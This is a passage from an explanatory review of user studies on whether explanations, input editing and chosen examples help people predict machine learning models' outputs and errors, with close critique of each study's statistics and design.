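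### A 65% chance of scoring higher

The analysis covers 107 of the 200 participants, 54 who read the written report and 53 who used the menu. Most were laypeople, and 97 of them rated their knowledge of machine learning as moderate or lower.

The researchers compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every menu user with every report reader (54 × 53 = 2,862 pairs) and counts how often one side scores higher, with a tie counting as half. In the final test, this count, called U, was 1003 for the report readers, or 35% of the pairs. A randomly chosen menu user therefore outscores a randomly chosen report reader about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were equally good. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 75%.

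The numbers differ slightly between the preprint and the version that Mindlin and colleagues published at ECAI 2024. The percentages and two-sided p-values below are calculated from the published U values, assuming that U counts the same group's wins before and after.

| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| U before learning | 1329 | 1387 |
| Chance that a menu user is ahead | 54% | 52% |
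| Reported p-value | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| U after learning | 1003 | 998 |
| Chance that a menu user is ahead | 65% | 65% |
| Reported p-value | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The reported p-values match a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage in only one direction, though neither version of the paper mentions this. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the written report is better, roughly doubles them. At 0.008, the result is still unlikely to be due to chance, and the groups started nearly level. The paper's text doesn't give the number of cases each group got right. Depending on how widely the scores spread, a 65% chance of being ahead could reflect a lead of half a case out of ten or of nearly two.

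The groups did not differ significantly in perceived understanding, in confidence about their final answers, or in their scores on the altered cases during the learning rounds. The last result is puzzling because it means both groups predicted the model about equally well right after seeing the explanations, and the menu users pulled ahead only in the final test. Perhaps choosing a question makes the answer easier to remember. The preprint also reports a correlation of 0.43 between report readers' first and final scores, and the researchers say that these participants often kept their original predictions after the learning phase. They may have skimmed a long page and relied on their intuitions. If so, a shorter report might have worked as well as the menu.

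### Which questions the best improvers asked

To see what helped, the preprint compares 15 menu users who gained at least three points between the first and final tests with 15 who gained nothing or got worse. The biggest difference was that the best improvers requested single-feature changes much more often. They also looked somewhat more often at how a feature's values are distributed. They typically started with the most important features and then tried changing individual ones, whereas the weakest improvers more often went straight to single-feature changes and stopped sooner.

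Yet both groups of users rated single-feature changes as the least useful explanation, perhaps because each click gives an answer about only one attribute of one person. The learning cases differed from the test cases in only a few attributes, so to predict a test case from a learning case, users needed to know which attribute switches the prediction. The test may therefore have favoured this type of question more than everyday use would.

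It is also unclear whether the questions caused the improvement. Participants chose their own questions, and those who improved most asked more of them, so greater effort could explain both the questions and the scores. Someone who started with eight out of ten couldn't gain three points, so those who improved most all started with room to improve. According to the conference version, the first test was scored against people's actual incomes and the final test against the model's output. If the model was wrong about two of the ten people, a participant who knew all ten incomes and learned nothing would drop from ten to eight.

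The conference version instead defines the two sets as the top and bottom 15% by final score. It still has 15 people in each, although 15% of 53 is about eight. It also reports a correlation of 0.51 between final scores and questions about specific features, whereas the preprint reports no significant correlation except the one among report readers. It is a reasonable hypothesis that people learn more by starting with an overview and then testing single features, but confirming it would take an experiment that assigns the questions people ask.

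### Familiar cases and missing participants

Before the main study, the researchers used a diabetes model to pilot the experiment on 80 computer science students, and it went badly. The students didn't know the medical terms, and some searched online or guessed. They also had trouble remembering numerical thresholds, which varied from patient to patient. The test cases in the learning phase were randomly chosen patients, and they differed too much from the patients in the explanations for the students to apply what they had just learned.

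For the main study, the researchers switched to income data with mostly categorical attributes and made the cases resemble each other. They created the learning cases by changing one to three attributes of the ten people used in both the first and final tests, then altered those cases again for the practice predictions. By the final test, participants had therefore seen two altered versions of every person in it. They couldn't do well just by repeating the model's output for an altered version, because the researchers balanced changes that switched the prediction against changes that didn't. But participants never had to predict the model's output for someone unfamiliar. A loan officer's next applicant is much more like the randomly chosen patients in the pre-study. Because the researchers changed both the data and the selection of cases, we can't tell whether people could have managed random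 cases with the easier income data.

The exclusions are a more serious problem for the comparison. The researchers dropped 93 people, nearly half of those they had recruited. Some had not finished, had failed the attention checks or had rushed. The researchers also removed anyone who, in the final test, cited "Work Life Balance" as a reason for a prediction. This was a meaningless attribute they had added to every record.

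That filter removes people for misunderstanding the model, which is close to what the study was measuring, and it may not have affected both groups equally. The written report always stated that Work Life Balance was the least important attribute. Menu users learned this only if they asked a question that revealed it, so those who asked few questions were more likely to miss it. Removing them would leave a more diligent menu group and exaggerate its advantage. The filter could instead understate that advantage if many report readers skipped that line. The final groups were similar in size, but they could still differ in the kinds of people who remained. The paper doesn't report how many people the filter removed or from which group, and it has no analysis of everyone who finished.

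The study also can't show whether either group learned to foresee the model's errors, since it measures forward simulation without separating the cases the model got right from those it got wrong. The ten test cases may have included very few errors. The researchers balanced them by income, not by whether the model was correct. They report how well the model ranks high earners above low earners (it gets 90% of such pairs right), but not how often its final classification is correct. Hase and Bansal's network was right on about 83% of similar records. At that rate, the model would get one or two of the ten cases wrong, and the menu users could have gained their whole advantage on the other eight or nine. They might have learned only that investment gains go with high incomes, which helps in predicting a mostly accurate model but not in spotting its errors.

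In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants study explanations of three image classifiers' predictions and choose the most accurate classifier. This comes a little closer to testing whether people can recognise a model's errors, because participants must judge correctness. But they judge whole models, so someone could pick the best of the three without knowing which images it will get wrong.

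### What Hase and Bansal's baseline adds

Hase and Bansal introduced this form of before-and-after test, and their version has a stricter baseline because the first score already includes whatever people can learn from the model's outputs alone. Mindlin and colleagues' participants took the first test knowing nothing about the model, then saw its outputs and the explanations together, so any improvement could come entirely from the outputs. The comparison between menu and report is still valid because both groups saw the outputs, but neither group's gain shows that explanations were better than a plain list of predictions.

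The explanation by example in Hase and Bansal's study came from a prototype model, which classifies an input by comparing it with stored representative cases. A neural network $g$ turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers, and the score for class $c$ depends on the nearest of that class's prototypes $p_k$:

$$f(x)_c = \max_{p_k \in P_c} e^{-\lVert g(x) - p_k \rVert^2}$$

A closer prototype gives a score nearer to 1, and the model picks the class with the highest score. The user sees the closest prototype and up to six features that made it a match. Unlike LIME's approximation, this explanation shows part of the model's actual calculation.

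In one counterfactual simulation item, the model had rated a film review as positive. The explanation suggested that it did so because the review resembled another lukewarm review built around a "but". The edited review replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the "but" and the "funny moment". It still resembled the other review, which suggested that the rating would stay positive, and it did. Among people who had either this explanation or LIME's, three of six answers were right beforehand and five of six afterwards.

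The 9.5-point gain from prototypes across all such items has a 95% interval from about 1 to 18 points and a p-value of 0.032. It was the only significant effect among ten comparisons (five explanation methods, each with two kinds of simulation). If no method worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about 28%. The lack of any gain in forward simulation is another reason to doubt the effect, though Hase and Bansal have a plausible explanation for it. In the counterfactual test, people could see the prototype next to the case they were judging, while in the forward test they had to remember it, and some said this was hard.

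Hase and Bansal also gave people four types of explanation at once, much as the written report did in the later study. This raised accuracy by 7.4 points in counterfactual simulation and lowered it by 2.1 points in forward simulation, but either change could be due to chance. Participants nevertheless rated the combination among the best explanations. In general, ratings predicted performance poorly. On the film reviews, accuracy with explanations rated 5 out of 7 was between 2.9 points lower and 5.2 points higher than with explanations rated 4.

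The most useful number for error prediction may be the 69.7% that participants averaged in forward simulation after studying only the 16 unexplained cases. Since the model was wrong on half of the test cases, even participants who predicted every correct output would have needed to match about 39% of the wrong ones to reach that average. Some of those matches may have come from people misreading a review in the same way as the model, without expecting a mistake. Hase and Bansal don't give separate scores for right and wrong outputs, and they didn't test anyone who had seen no examples, so it's hard to say how much of the 39% came from studying the cases.

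## Examples that users make themselves by editing inputs

In the study by Mindlin and colleagues, people could ask what would happen if one attribute changed, but the software chose which values to try. With a what-if editor, users choose the values themselves. Experiments show that people can use such editors to learn how a simple model behaves. There is much less evidence that people learn to tell when a model is wrong, partly because they try only the changes that occur to them.

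### Learning a simple model by changing its inputs

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm for admitting students to a master's programme. They invented 100 applicants based on a public university's statistics, graded each one themselves, and fitted a linear model, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. The model uses 15 attributes to sort applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept.

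The researchers randomly assigned 199 people, recruited online, to five groups. Two groups could edit an applicant's attributes and see the new decision. Two others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. One group in each pair also had a bar chart showing how the attributes added up to the decision. The fifth group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered 12 questions, a mixture of forward and counterfactual simulation, about what the algorithm would decide and how particular changes would affect its decisions. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

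| Group | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants and chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Editable applicants | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Editable applicants and chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

According to the paper, editing added 2.06 correct answers, 0.51 points of self-rated understanding and 4.75 minutes. These figures are probably a little too high, because the baseline in the paper's regression lies between the averages of the first two groups, which suggests that the researchers pooled people who saw fixed applicants with people who saw none. Comparing the group averages directly, editing adds between 1.5 and 1.8 correct answers, about 0.4 points of self-rated understanding and a little over four minutes. The gain in correct answers is still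 far too large to be chance, but the gain in self-rated understanding is only borderline significant. Trust in the algorithm hardly differed between the groups.

Browsing fixed applicants without the chart gave no significant benefit over the bare list, so people learned more from examples they made than from examples they received. A likely reason is that two ready-made applicants differ in many attributes at once. In a linear model with score $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$, changing only attribute $j$ by $\delta$ changes the score by $w_j\delta$, so a single edit isolates one weight. In a more complicated model, the effect of an edit can depend on the other attributes, so what the user learns from one applicant may not apply to the next.

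Cheng and colleagues did not measure people's intuitions before they used the software. Most people would guess that better grades help. Because people were randomly assigned to groups, such guesses can't explain the differences between groups, and the list-only group's scores show roughly how well people do with intuition. But the scores don't show whether editing corrected people's wrong expectations or mostly confirmed right ones. The researchers anticipated part of this problem by hiding the names of some attributes and asking three questions about them, where intuition would be useless. However, the paper gives only total scores, and separate scores for those three questions would have been informative.

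It is also unclear whether people could use the editor during the quiz. According to the procedure, they explored first and answered afterwards, but the results mention time spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If the editor was available, people could have looked up some answers by making the edit they were asked about, much as they could with TalkToModel. Either way, no quiz question asked whether the algorithm's decision was right.

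### Fooling a model without being able to predict it

The hotel-review experiment in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* comes closer to revealing a model's weaknesses. Its models classify reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, participants first guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in its answer. They saw the new prediction and confidence after each edit. The 173 participants each worked through 20 training and 10 test reviews, averaging 7.5 edits per review, or about 225 edits each.

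The groups differed in the explanation they saw during training. One model was a simple linear classifier that gives each word a weight, and some participants saw those weights as highlights in the text. The other was BERT, a neural language model. Participants saw either no explanation of BERT, highlights from one of two standard methods (LIME and integrated gradients), or highlights from a linear model trained to copy BERT's answers. The researchers trained this copy on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group also saw the 20 words that the copy associated most strongly with each class. The test rounds showed no explanations, but participants still saw how the model responded to their edits.

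| Model and explanation in training | Outputs guessed correctly | Drop in confidence at test | Predictions flipped at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| BERT, linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
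| BERT, linear imitation and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

For the linear model, showing participants the weights raised the share of flipped predictions from 8.2% to 36.7%. Little of that benefit remained at test, where the advantage in lowering confidence was about three points (95% interval −0.2 to 6.0). The paper reports this as significant at the 5% level in its text but only at the 10% level in its table. For BERT, neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped at test. The imitation's highlights may have helped, though that interval also includes zero. Only combining the highlights with word lists clearly helped, adding 14.3 points to the drop in confidence and 18.7 points to the share of flipped predictions. It is a little surprising that people got more use out of a rough copy of BERT than out of explanations computed from BERT itself. General word lists are probably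 easier to remember and reuse than highlights in one review.

A flipped prediction can be real evidence of a weakness here because the edited review has a known answer, unlike most hypothetical cases created by what-if edits. Participants could change a review's details and wording, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but not the experience it described. A fake review remains fake after that edit, so if the model classified it as fake before and genuine afterwards, the edit has produced an error. When the original prediction was wrong, which happened for roughly one review in ten, a flip corrects it instead. A drop in confidence without a flip is weaker evidence. In the paper's illustration, an edit lowers the model's confidence by 1.3 points to 96.8% without changing its answer.

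Flipping the model's prediction is a different task from predicting its errors. The participant edits a review to create a difficult case, using the model's displayed confidence as a guide, but never has to judge whether the model is wrong about an unedited review. Reviews with the wording that fools the model may also be rare outside the experiment.

The group with the word lists was by far the best at fooling BERT, but it guessed BERT's outputs correctly only 55.7% of the time, slightly less often than the group with no explanation. No other explanation reliably improved the guesses either. According to earlier research that the paper cites, people can tell genuine from fake reviews about 60% of the time. If someone with that accuracy ignored the model and judged only whether the review was genuine, their answers would match those of a model that is right 90% of the time in about $0.6 \times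 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$ of cases, assuming that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Participants did about that well after seeing the model respond to a couple of hundred edits.

The researchers suggest that people may pick up a few associations without understanding how they combine. Someone can lower the model's confidence by knowing one word that pushes the score in the right direction, but predicting the output takes some sense of how the effects of all the words add up. However, the accuracy figures pool early and late reviews, so they could hide some improvement during the session. Every group could also edit, including those without explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of editing itself.

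### Doctors who edited heartbeats

People who know a subject well should be better at recognising a wrong answer when an edit produces one. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a study with eleven physicians and three final-year medical students. The model sorts single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into a normal class and three abnormal ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.3%, but it is right only about 70% of the time on two rare classes, supraventricular ectopic and fusion beats. At the published rates, those classes make up 3.5% of heartbeats but about 60% of the model's errors.

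Participants worked with three displays. A baseline display gave the model's confidence and highlighted the parts of the signal that LIME rated important. A second showed the 50 training heartbeats that the model treated as most similar, with their labels. It included neighbours from every class, unlike the same-label search that Ma describes. The third added an editor that let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen any part of the signal. Each display came with 12 heartbeats, four of which the model had misclassified.

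| | Baseline | Similar heartbeats | Similar heartbeats and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the baseline, participants agreed with wrong answers slightly more often than with right ones. When they were shown similar heartbeats, they agreed with right answers more often, and the editor brought no further improvement. These figures measure reliance, and the researchers counted "not sure" as not agreeing, so a lower figure often means that a doctor wanted more information. Each figure in the bottom row is based on 56 judgements, from 14 people who each saw four errors per display.

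The participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain the numbers. With the baseline, seven leaned towards the correct class but then reasoned their way to the model's wrong answer. When shown similar heartbeats, participants compared neighbours from different classes and found clinical reasons for the model's uncertainty. One noticed that the neighbours labelled normal had a P-wave (a small bump before the main spike) and the supraventricular ones did not, so the model's uncertainty was probably about whether the new heartbeat had one. Another asked why some heartbeats labelled normal looked abnormal. This was a good question, because the labellers had also seen the surrounding heartbeats, which are not part of the model's input.

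Ten participants used the editor to test a hypothesis. One suspected that the model had called a beat ventricular because it was narrow. When the participant stretched the beat, its neighbours became mostly normal, as expected, which made the participant more confident in the model's original answer. The result supported the participant's guess about the model's behaviour, but it didn't show that the original answer was correct, because a model that relies too heavily on width would have responded in the same way.

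Other participants did learn something about the model's reliability. One saw a small edit switch the answer from supraventricular to normal and began, correctly, to doubt that the model could tell the two apart. In other cases, an edit that should have made a heartbeat look more abnormal moved the model's answer towards normal, and participants couldn't explain why. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of abnormal examples in the training data. Participants didn't think of this during the study, but they understood it when the researchers explained it afterwards.

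A think-aloud study is well suited to finding this kind of gap because it records what people considered and what they left out. It can't establish how much the editor helps. Explaining each decision may make people more careful than usual, and the editor always came last, so practice and fatigue could have affected its results. Participants also took no test on new heartbeats afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether they could predict the model's errors without the display.

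### Judging whether the model is right

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to testing error prediction, although participants could see the model's answer. Eighteen people with machine-learning expertise, mostly graduate students, looked at bird photographs with the species a model had assigned and decided whether to accept or reject its answer. The model was right on half of the photographs. In one condition, participants saw five training images of the predicted species, with lines linking matching parts. In the other, they could also choose which squares of a 7-by-7 grid the model should use, and see its new answer. Restricting the model to the beak and body is similar to covering up the rest of the bird photograph, although the photograph itself did not change.

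Interactivity made almost no difference. Participants judged 73.6% of cases correctly with the interactive version and 72.7% with the fixed one. When the model was wrong, they rejected its answer 59.4% and 60.1% of the time, respectively.

The interactive results also depended on how the model responded. If a wrong answer changed to the right one, participants rejected the original 65.4% of the time. If the same wrong answer came back after every attempt, they rejected it only 52.6% of the time, close to chance. They seem to have treated stability as a sign of correctness. Stability does carry some information, but it also makes a persistent error look more trustworthy. One of the medical students in the heartbeat study reasoned similarly, feeling "good with the machine" because its answer stayed at normal after several small edits. A systematic failure may be the kind of error that remains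 after such edits. However, participants tried fewer than two new selections per photograph, so the experiment provides little evidence about more persistent probing.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports larger randomized experiments in which people could edit the inputs themselves. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or guessed people's professions from short biographies, with advice from a model. Interactive explanations did not improve their decisions, but participants in the reoffending tasks found the model's help more useful when they had these explanations. They were also more likely to name age and race as important features, and less likely to name the features that mattered most statistically. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may reinforce existing biases. This analysis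 was exploratory and relied on the features participants named, so it doesn't establish which edits led to their answers.

### Failures that nobody thinks to test

A person's edits cover only the cases that person thinks of. The loan officer in the earlier example raised the applicant's income. She might next try lower debts and a longer credit history, since lenders care about those. If the model fails on self-employed applicants and she never changes the employment field, she can make a hundred edits without seeing the failure and feel reassured about the model.

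Suppose a share $q$ of someone's edits falls within a failure mode. If the edits are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^n$$

With the 225 edits of a typical participant in the hotel-review study, the chance of missing the failure is about 10% when $q$ is one in a hundred and 80% when $q$ is one in a thousand. When $q$ is zero, more edits don't help. The formula does not include how common the failure is in real use, so a person can miss a frequent failure because it seemed too ordinary to check. For the same reason, the share of errors among someone's edits can't be used to estimate the model's error rate. Starting from real cases helps somewhat, since an unexpected failure may be close to one of them.

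The way people test their ideas narrows the search further. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes the positive test strategy, in which people check a hypothesis by examining cases they expect to confirm it. The review distinguishes this from confirmation bias, which protects beliefs that people already hold. Positive testing is often sensible. If the officer suspects that the model misjudges self-employed applicants, trying several of them could prove her wrong, but it could not show her that the model also misjudges seasonal workers.

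People can find a pattern where there is none. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), twelve people wrote about their feelings while a meter appeared to rate their mood. The ratings were random. Many participants tested the meter, for example by adding positive words, yet the median judgment was that it was slightly accurate.

More recent work shows how few of the possible edits people try. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people mock-ups of a bird classifier in which they could switch six body parts between two appearances, allowing $2^6 = 64$ versions of each bird. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and restored it before trying another. Changing one part at a time is a good way to isolate causes, but it reaches at most seven of the 64 versions and misses any failure that depends on a combination. Participants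 had about two minutes per bird, and half of them found the edits overwhelming. Panigrahi and colleagues did not test whether people could predict errors, and they mention confirmation bias only as a risk for future research.

Sometimes people don't know what to try. The medical students in the heartbeat study often didn't use the editor because they felt they didn't know enough to form a hypothesis, and participants in general tended to skip it when the similar heartbeats all agreed. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) similarly reports that people checking an AI agent's work were often unsure what to question or what else to try.

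If people miss failures because they don't think of the right tests, suggesting tests should help them find more. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a study of 71 people who tried to provoke bad answers from a shopping assistant. Working alone, they succeeded in 4.0% of attempts on average. With AI agents that proposed tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, they succeeded in 14.2% and explored a wider range of attacks. This is the best recent evidence for the selection problem, but it is indirect. The study measured the effect of all the assistance together, so better-worded attacks may account for some of the gain. The suggestions also influenced what people tried next and sometimes narrowed it, so people could miss failures that the software overlooked.

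In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), seven of eight participants identified a failure in which text inside an image misleads the model, and all eight identified a gender bias. They did this by adjusting the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. Each task was built around one failure, so the study doesn't show what people would find in an open search. All eight also corrected both failures, including some who had not worked out what was wrong, much as the hotel-review participants could fool a model whose outputs they couldn't predict.

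None of these recent studies directly measures how many failures people miss because they never think to test for them. To do that, researchers would have to build in a failure that most people wouldn't expect, record every edit, and count how many people reach it. An experimenter who chooses the examples can make sure that everyone sees the failure. Another way to expose such failures is to combine the edits of people with different expectations. In the interviews behind *WeAudit* (2025), a tool for auditing generative AI, users often found harmful outputs once they began drawing on their own identities and experiences. Five of the seven industry practitioners said they wanted a varied group of users to find problems their own teams would miss.

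## Showing people the model's right and wrong answers

In four other studies, the experimenters, not the participants, chose the examples. None of them involves a dialogue, but they come closer to testing error prediction than most of the dialogue studies do.

### People expect the model to agree with them

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* that people start out assuming a model judges a case the way they do, a bias the paper calls belief projection. To test this, they showed people recruited online 150 photographs each. For each photograph, participants saw two category names, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one an image classifier had chosen. The classifier was right on 50 photographs and wrong on 100. When it was wrong, the options were the true category and the classifier's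 mistaken one, so a correct prediction required picking the exact error. Participants knew that the classifier sometimes made mistakes, but they got no feedback on their predictions.

Someone who recognises every photograph and expects the classifier to agree would predict all 50 of its correct answers and none of its 100 errors, scoring 33% overall. Person A did the same in the earlier example, on an easier set of cases. The 76 participants who saw only the photograph and the category names behaved similarly, predicting 85% of the correct answers and 33% of the errors. Across the whole experiment, familiar categories made people better at predicting the classifier when it was right and worse when it was wrong, so they were most likely to miss errors on the photographs they found easy.

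The data fit belief projection, but they also fit the simpler idea that people expect a classifier to be accurate. To predict its answer, someone who believes the classifier is nearly always right must still use their own judgement to work out the right answer. Yang and colleagues did not ask participants what they saw in each photograph, and used the true category in place of their answers. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed photographs that participants misjudged and knew they might be misjudging. The distinction matters little for error prediction, since either habit leads people to expect no errors on cases they find easy.

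### Choosing examples for a single case

To counter this habit, Yang and colleagues used Bayesian teaching, a method that chooses examples by simulating what a learner would conclude from them. In one of their cases, the photograph shows a barn with a weathervane, and the classifier calls it a flagpole. The software draws 1,000 random pairs of barn photographs and 1,000 random pairs of flagpole photographs from the training data, which can be combined into a million sets of four. For each set, it calculates how strongly a simulated learner who knows only those four photographs would favour the classifier's answer:

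$$f_L = \frac{p(d^* \mid \tau^{y^*})}{p(d^* \mid \tau^{y^*}) + p(d^* \mid \tau^{y})}$$

Here $d^*$ is the photograph, $\tau^{y^*}$ is the pair from the category the classifier chose, and $\tau^{y}$ is the pair from the other category. $f_L$ is close to 1 when the photograph resembles the two flagpoles much more than the two barns. The software treats a set as helpful if $f_L$ is above 0.8. Resemblance means similarity in the classifier's internal features, so the method works only to the extent that people notice the same similarities.

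One group of 66 participants saw helpful examples and heat maps, a kind of feature attribution marking the parts of a photograph that most influenced the classifier. The table compares this group with the group that had no explanation. The last row applies both groups' scores to a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

| Outputs predicted correctly | No explanation | Helpful examples and heat maps |
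|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All 150 photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| If the classifier were right 80% of the time (calculated) | 74.7% | 71.9% |

People who saw explanations predicted more of the classifier's errors, but they also expected more errors where there were none. According to the paper's regression coefficients, explanations multiplied the odds that a person would expect a mistake by about 1.6 when the classifier was wrong and by about 1.5 when it was right. People became more doubtful overall but hardly any better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Their total score still rose because the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs. If people scored the same on right and wrong answers with another classifier, explanations would lower the total score whenever that classifier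 was right on more than about 64% of cases.

The full experiment had 631 participants in 15 conditions, which lets us separate the effect of the examples from that of the heat maps. The extra doubt came from the heat maps, which multiplied the odds of expecting a mistake by about 1.5 when the classifier was wrong and 1.8 when it was right. Examples had no significant effect in either case compared with no examples. Compared with more varied examples, the helpful ones roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, they raised those odds by about 6%, which could be chance.

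Even on correct answers, some of the apparent benefit may come from harm done by misleading examples in the comparison. The paper calls the comparison examples random, but the researchers split them evenly between sets that strongly favoured the classifier's answer and sets that strongly favoured the alternative. About half of them would therefore mislead the simulated learner.

It isn't surprising that these examples did little to help participants predict errors, because they were training photographs presented under their category names, and none showed the classifier making a mistake. A participant who sees a barn in a photograph will still see one after looking at two examples of flagpoles. The software also needs the classifier's answer before it can select examples, because it looks for ones that point towards that answer. This is adequate for explaining a decision the classifier has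 already made, but a loan officer who wants to know whether the next recommendation will be wrong needs to have learned something from earlier cases.

### Fifty guesses with feedback

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of learning directly. Its visual question answering (VQA) model answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. In the error prediction task, people saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, without seeing its answer. In a separate forward simulation task, other people tried to name the model's exact answer.

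Each participant worked with a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?" or "How many people are there?", across 100 photographs. The first 50 were for practice and the other 50 were for the test. Some participants got feedback after each practice guess. In the error prediction task, they learned whether the model had been right, and in the other task, they saw the model's answer. Nobody got feedback during the test.

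| | No feedback | Feedback in practice | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% (always saying "right") |
| What will the model answer? | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (always giving its most common answer to that question) |

Feedback raised error prediction by 13 points, the clearest such improvement among the four studies. It is less clear what people learned, because the question never changed and participants could also learn from 50 rounds of feedback how often the model got it right. Suppose the model's accuracy on the seven questions was 95%, 90%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 25% and 20%, which averages about 59%, close to the real figure. Someone who learned only whether their question was usually easy or hard for the model, and then gave the same reply 50 times, would score 77% on average without telling any two photographs apart.

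Those seven figures are invented, and the real ones may be less extreme. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the model's failures from the question and the photograph, and it reached only 65% accuracy. It would probably have done better if the question alone were such a strong predictor. Participants' comments also suggest that they looked for patterns in the photographs. One thought the model chose the brightest colour, and another wondered whether it could identify an animal when the face was visible. But the researchers report only total accuracy. Separate scores for the model's right and wrong answers, or for each of the seven questions, would show how much people learned about individual photographs.

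The gain in forward simulation is easier to interpret because people beat the baseline for their own question by about 20 points, so they must have learned more than one stock answer. With "What time is it?", they learned that the model gives answers like "daytime" rather than clock times, and that certain kinds of scene go with certain answers. But this task used randomly chosen photographs, and earlier research suggests that the question makes no sense for about 79% of such pairings. If the question asks what colour the umbrella is and the photograph has no umbrella, no colour is correct. People learned how the model tends to answer, which is useful but doesn't tell them when it will be wrong on a sensible question.

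Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested two kinds of heat map and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers left out. None of these explanations made a significant difference in either task, with or without feedback. The study had 280 participants across both tasks and all conditions, fewer than 30 per condition on average, so it could have missed a small benefit.

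The confidence chart also contained little that people could use to predict failures. A simple rule based on the model's confidence in its top answer predicted failures with 60% accuracy, and a neural network that used the top five confidence values reached 61%. A network that used the values for all 1,000 answers reached 81%, so the model's output did contain information about its failures, but people could not read it off a chart. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

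### Teaching people a rule about when to rely on an AI

With feedback alone, people have to work out the pattern for themselves. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed a lesson that helps them put it into words. Participants received questions about short Wikipedia passages and could either answer each one themselves or hand it to an AI.

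The researchers simulated the AI. They sorted the questions into 11 topics, including plants, films, soccer and politics, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. They had first analysed a real question-answering model and found only a few small areas where it did badly. It did noticeably worse on one group of questions, but they could see no theme in them. With the simulated AI, they could say exactly what a correct rule would be, such as "the AI is bad at questions about plants". Its failure modes were also far clearer than the real model's.

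The software chooses teaching cases with the help of a simulated student. This student has some prior habit about when to hand questions over, and keeps to it unless a new question closely resembles a teaching case, in which event the student follows that case's advice. If $D_t$ is the set of cases chosen so far and $L$ is the number of mistakes that the student and the AI make together, the next step adds the case $z$, with a surrounding region of size $\gamma$, that reduces the mistakes most:

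$$(z, \gamma) = \arg\min_{z_i,\, \gamma} \; L\big(D_t \cup \{(z_i, \gamma)\}\big)$$

In the version used with real participants, all questions in a region must call for the same action. A region therefore can't mix questions the AI gets right with ones it gets wrong if the student would need different advice for them. Under that condition, Mozannar and colleagues prove that choosing one case at a time achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reduction in mistakes that the best set of the same size would bring. The proof applies to people who learn like the simulated student.

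Each of the nine teaching cases had four steps:

1. The participant answered the question or handed it over.
2. The participant saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. The software showed two contrasting questions from the edge of the region, one just inside it and one just outside, which called for opposite actions. It also listed ten words typical of the region.
4. The participant wrote a rule describing the region and what to do there.

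The test had 15 new questions, of which the AI would get seven right and eight wrong. Participants could reread their rules but couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding. Half of the 50 people who took this lesson had written accurate rules. Another 14 had written rules that were too broad, too narrow or about something else, such as whether the question used the same phrases as the passage. The remaining 11 had written irrelevant remarks.

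A second group of 50 had a lesson built around LIME, with 18 cases but no contrasting questions or word lists. Only 14 of the 50 wrote accurate rules. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but because the lessons differed in several ways, it could come from the choice of cases, the contrasting questions, the word lists or all three together.

Writing a good rule improved people's decisions less than one might expect. The table shows how often each group handed over questions, calculated from the paper's averages. A third group had no lesson but could see the AI's answer during the test.

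| Group | Handed over when the AI was right | Handed over when the AI was wrong |
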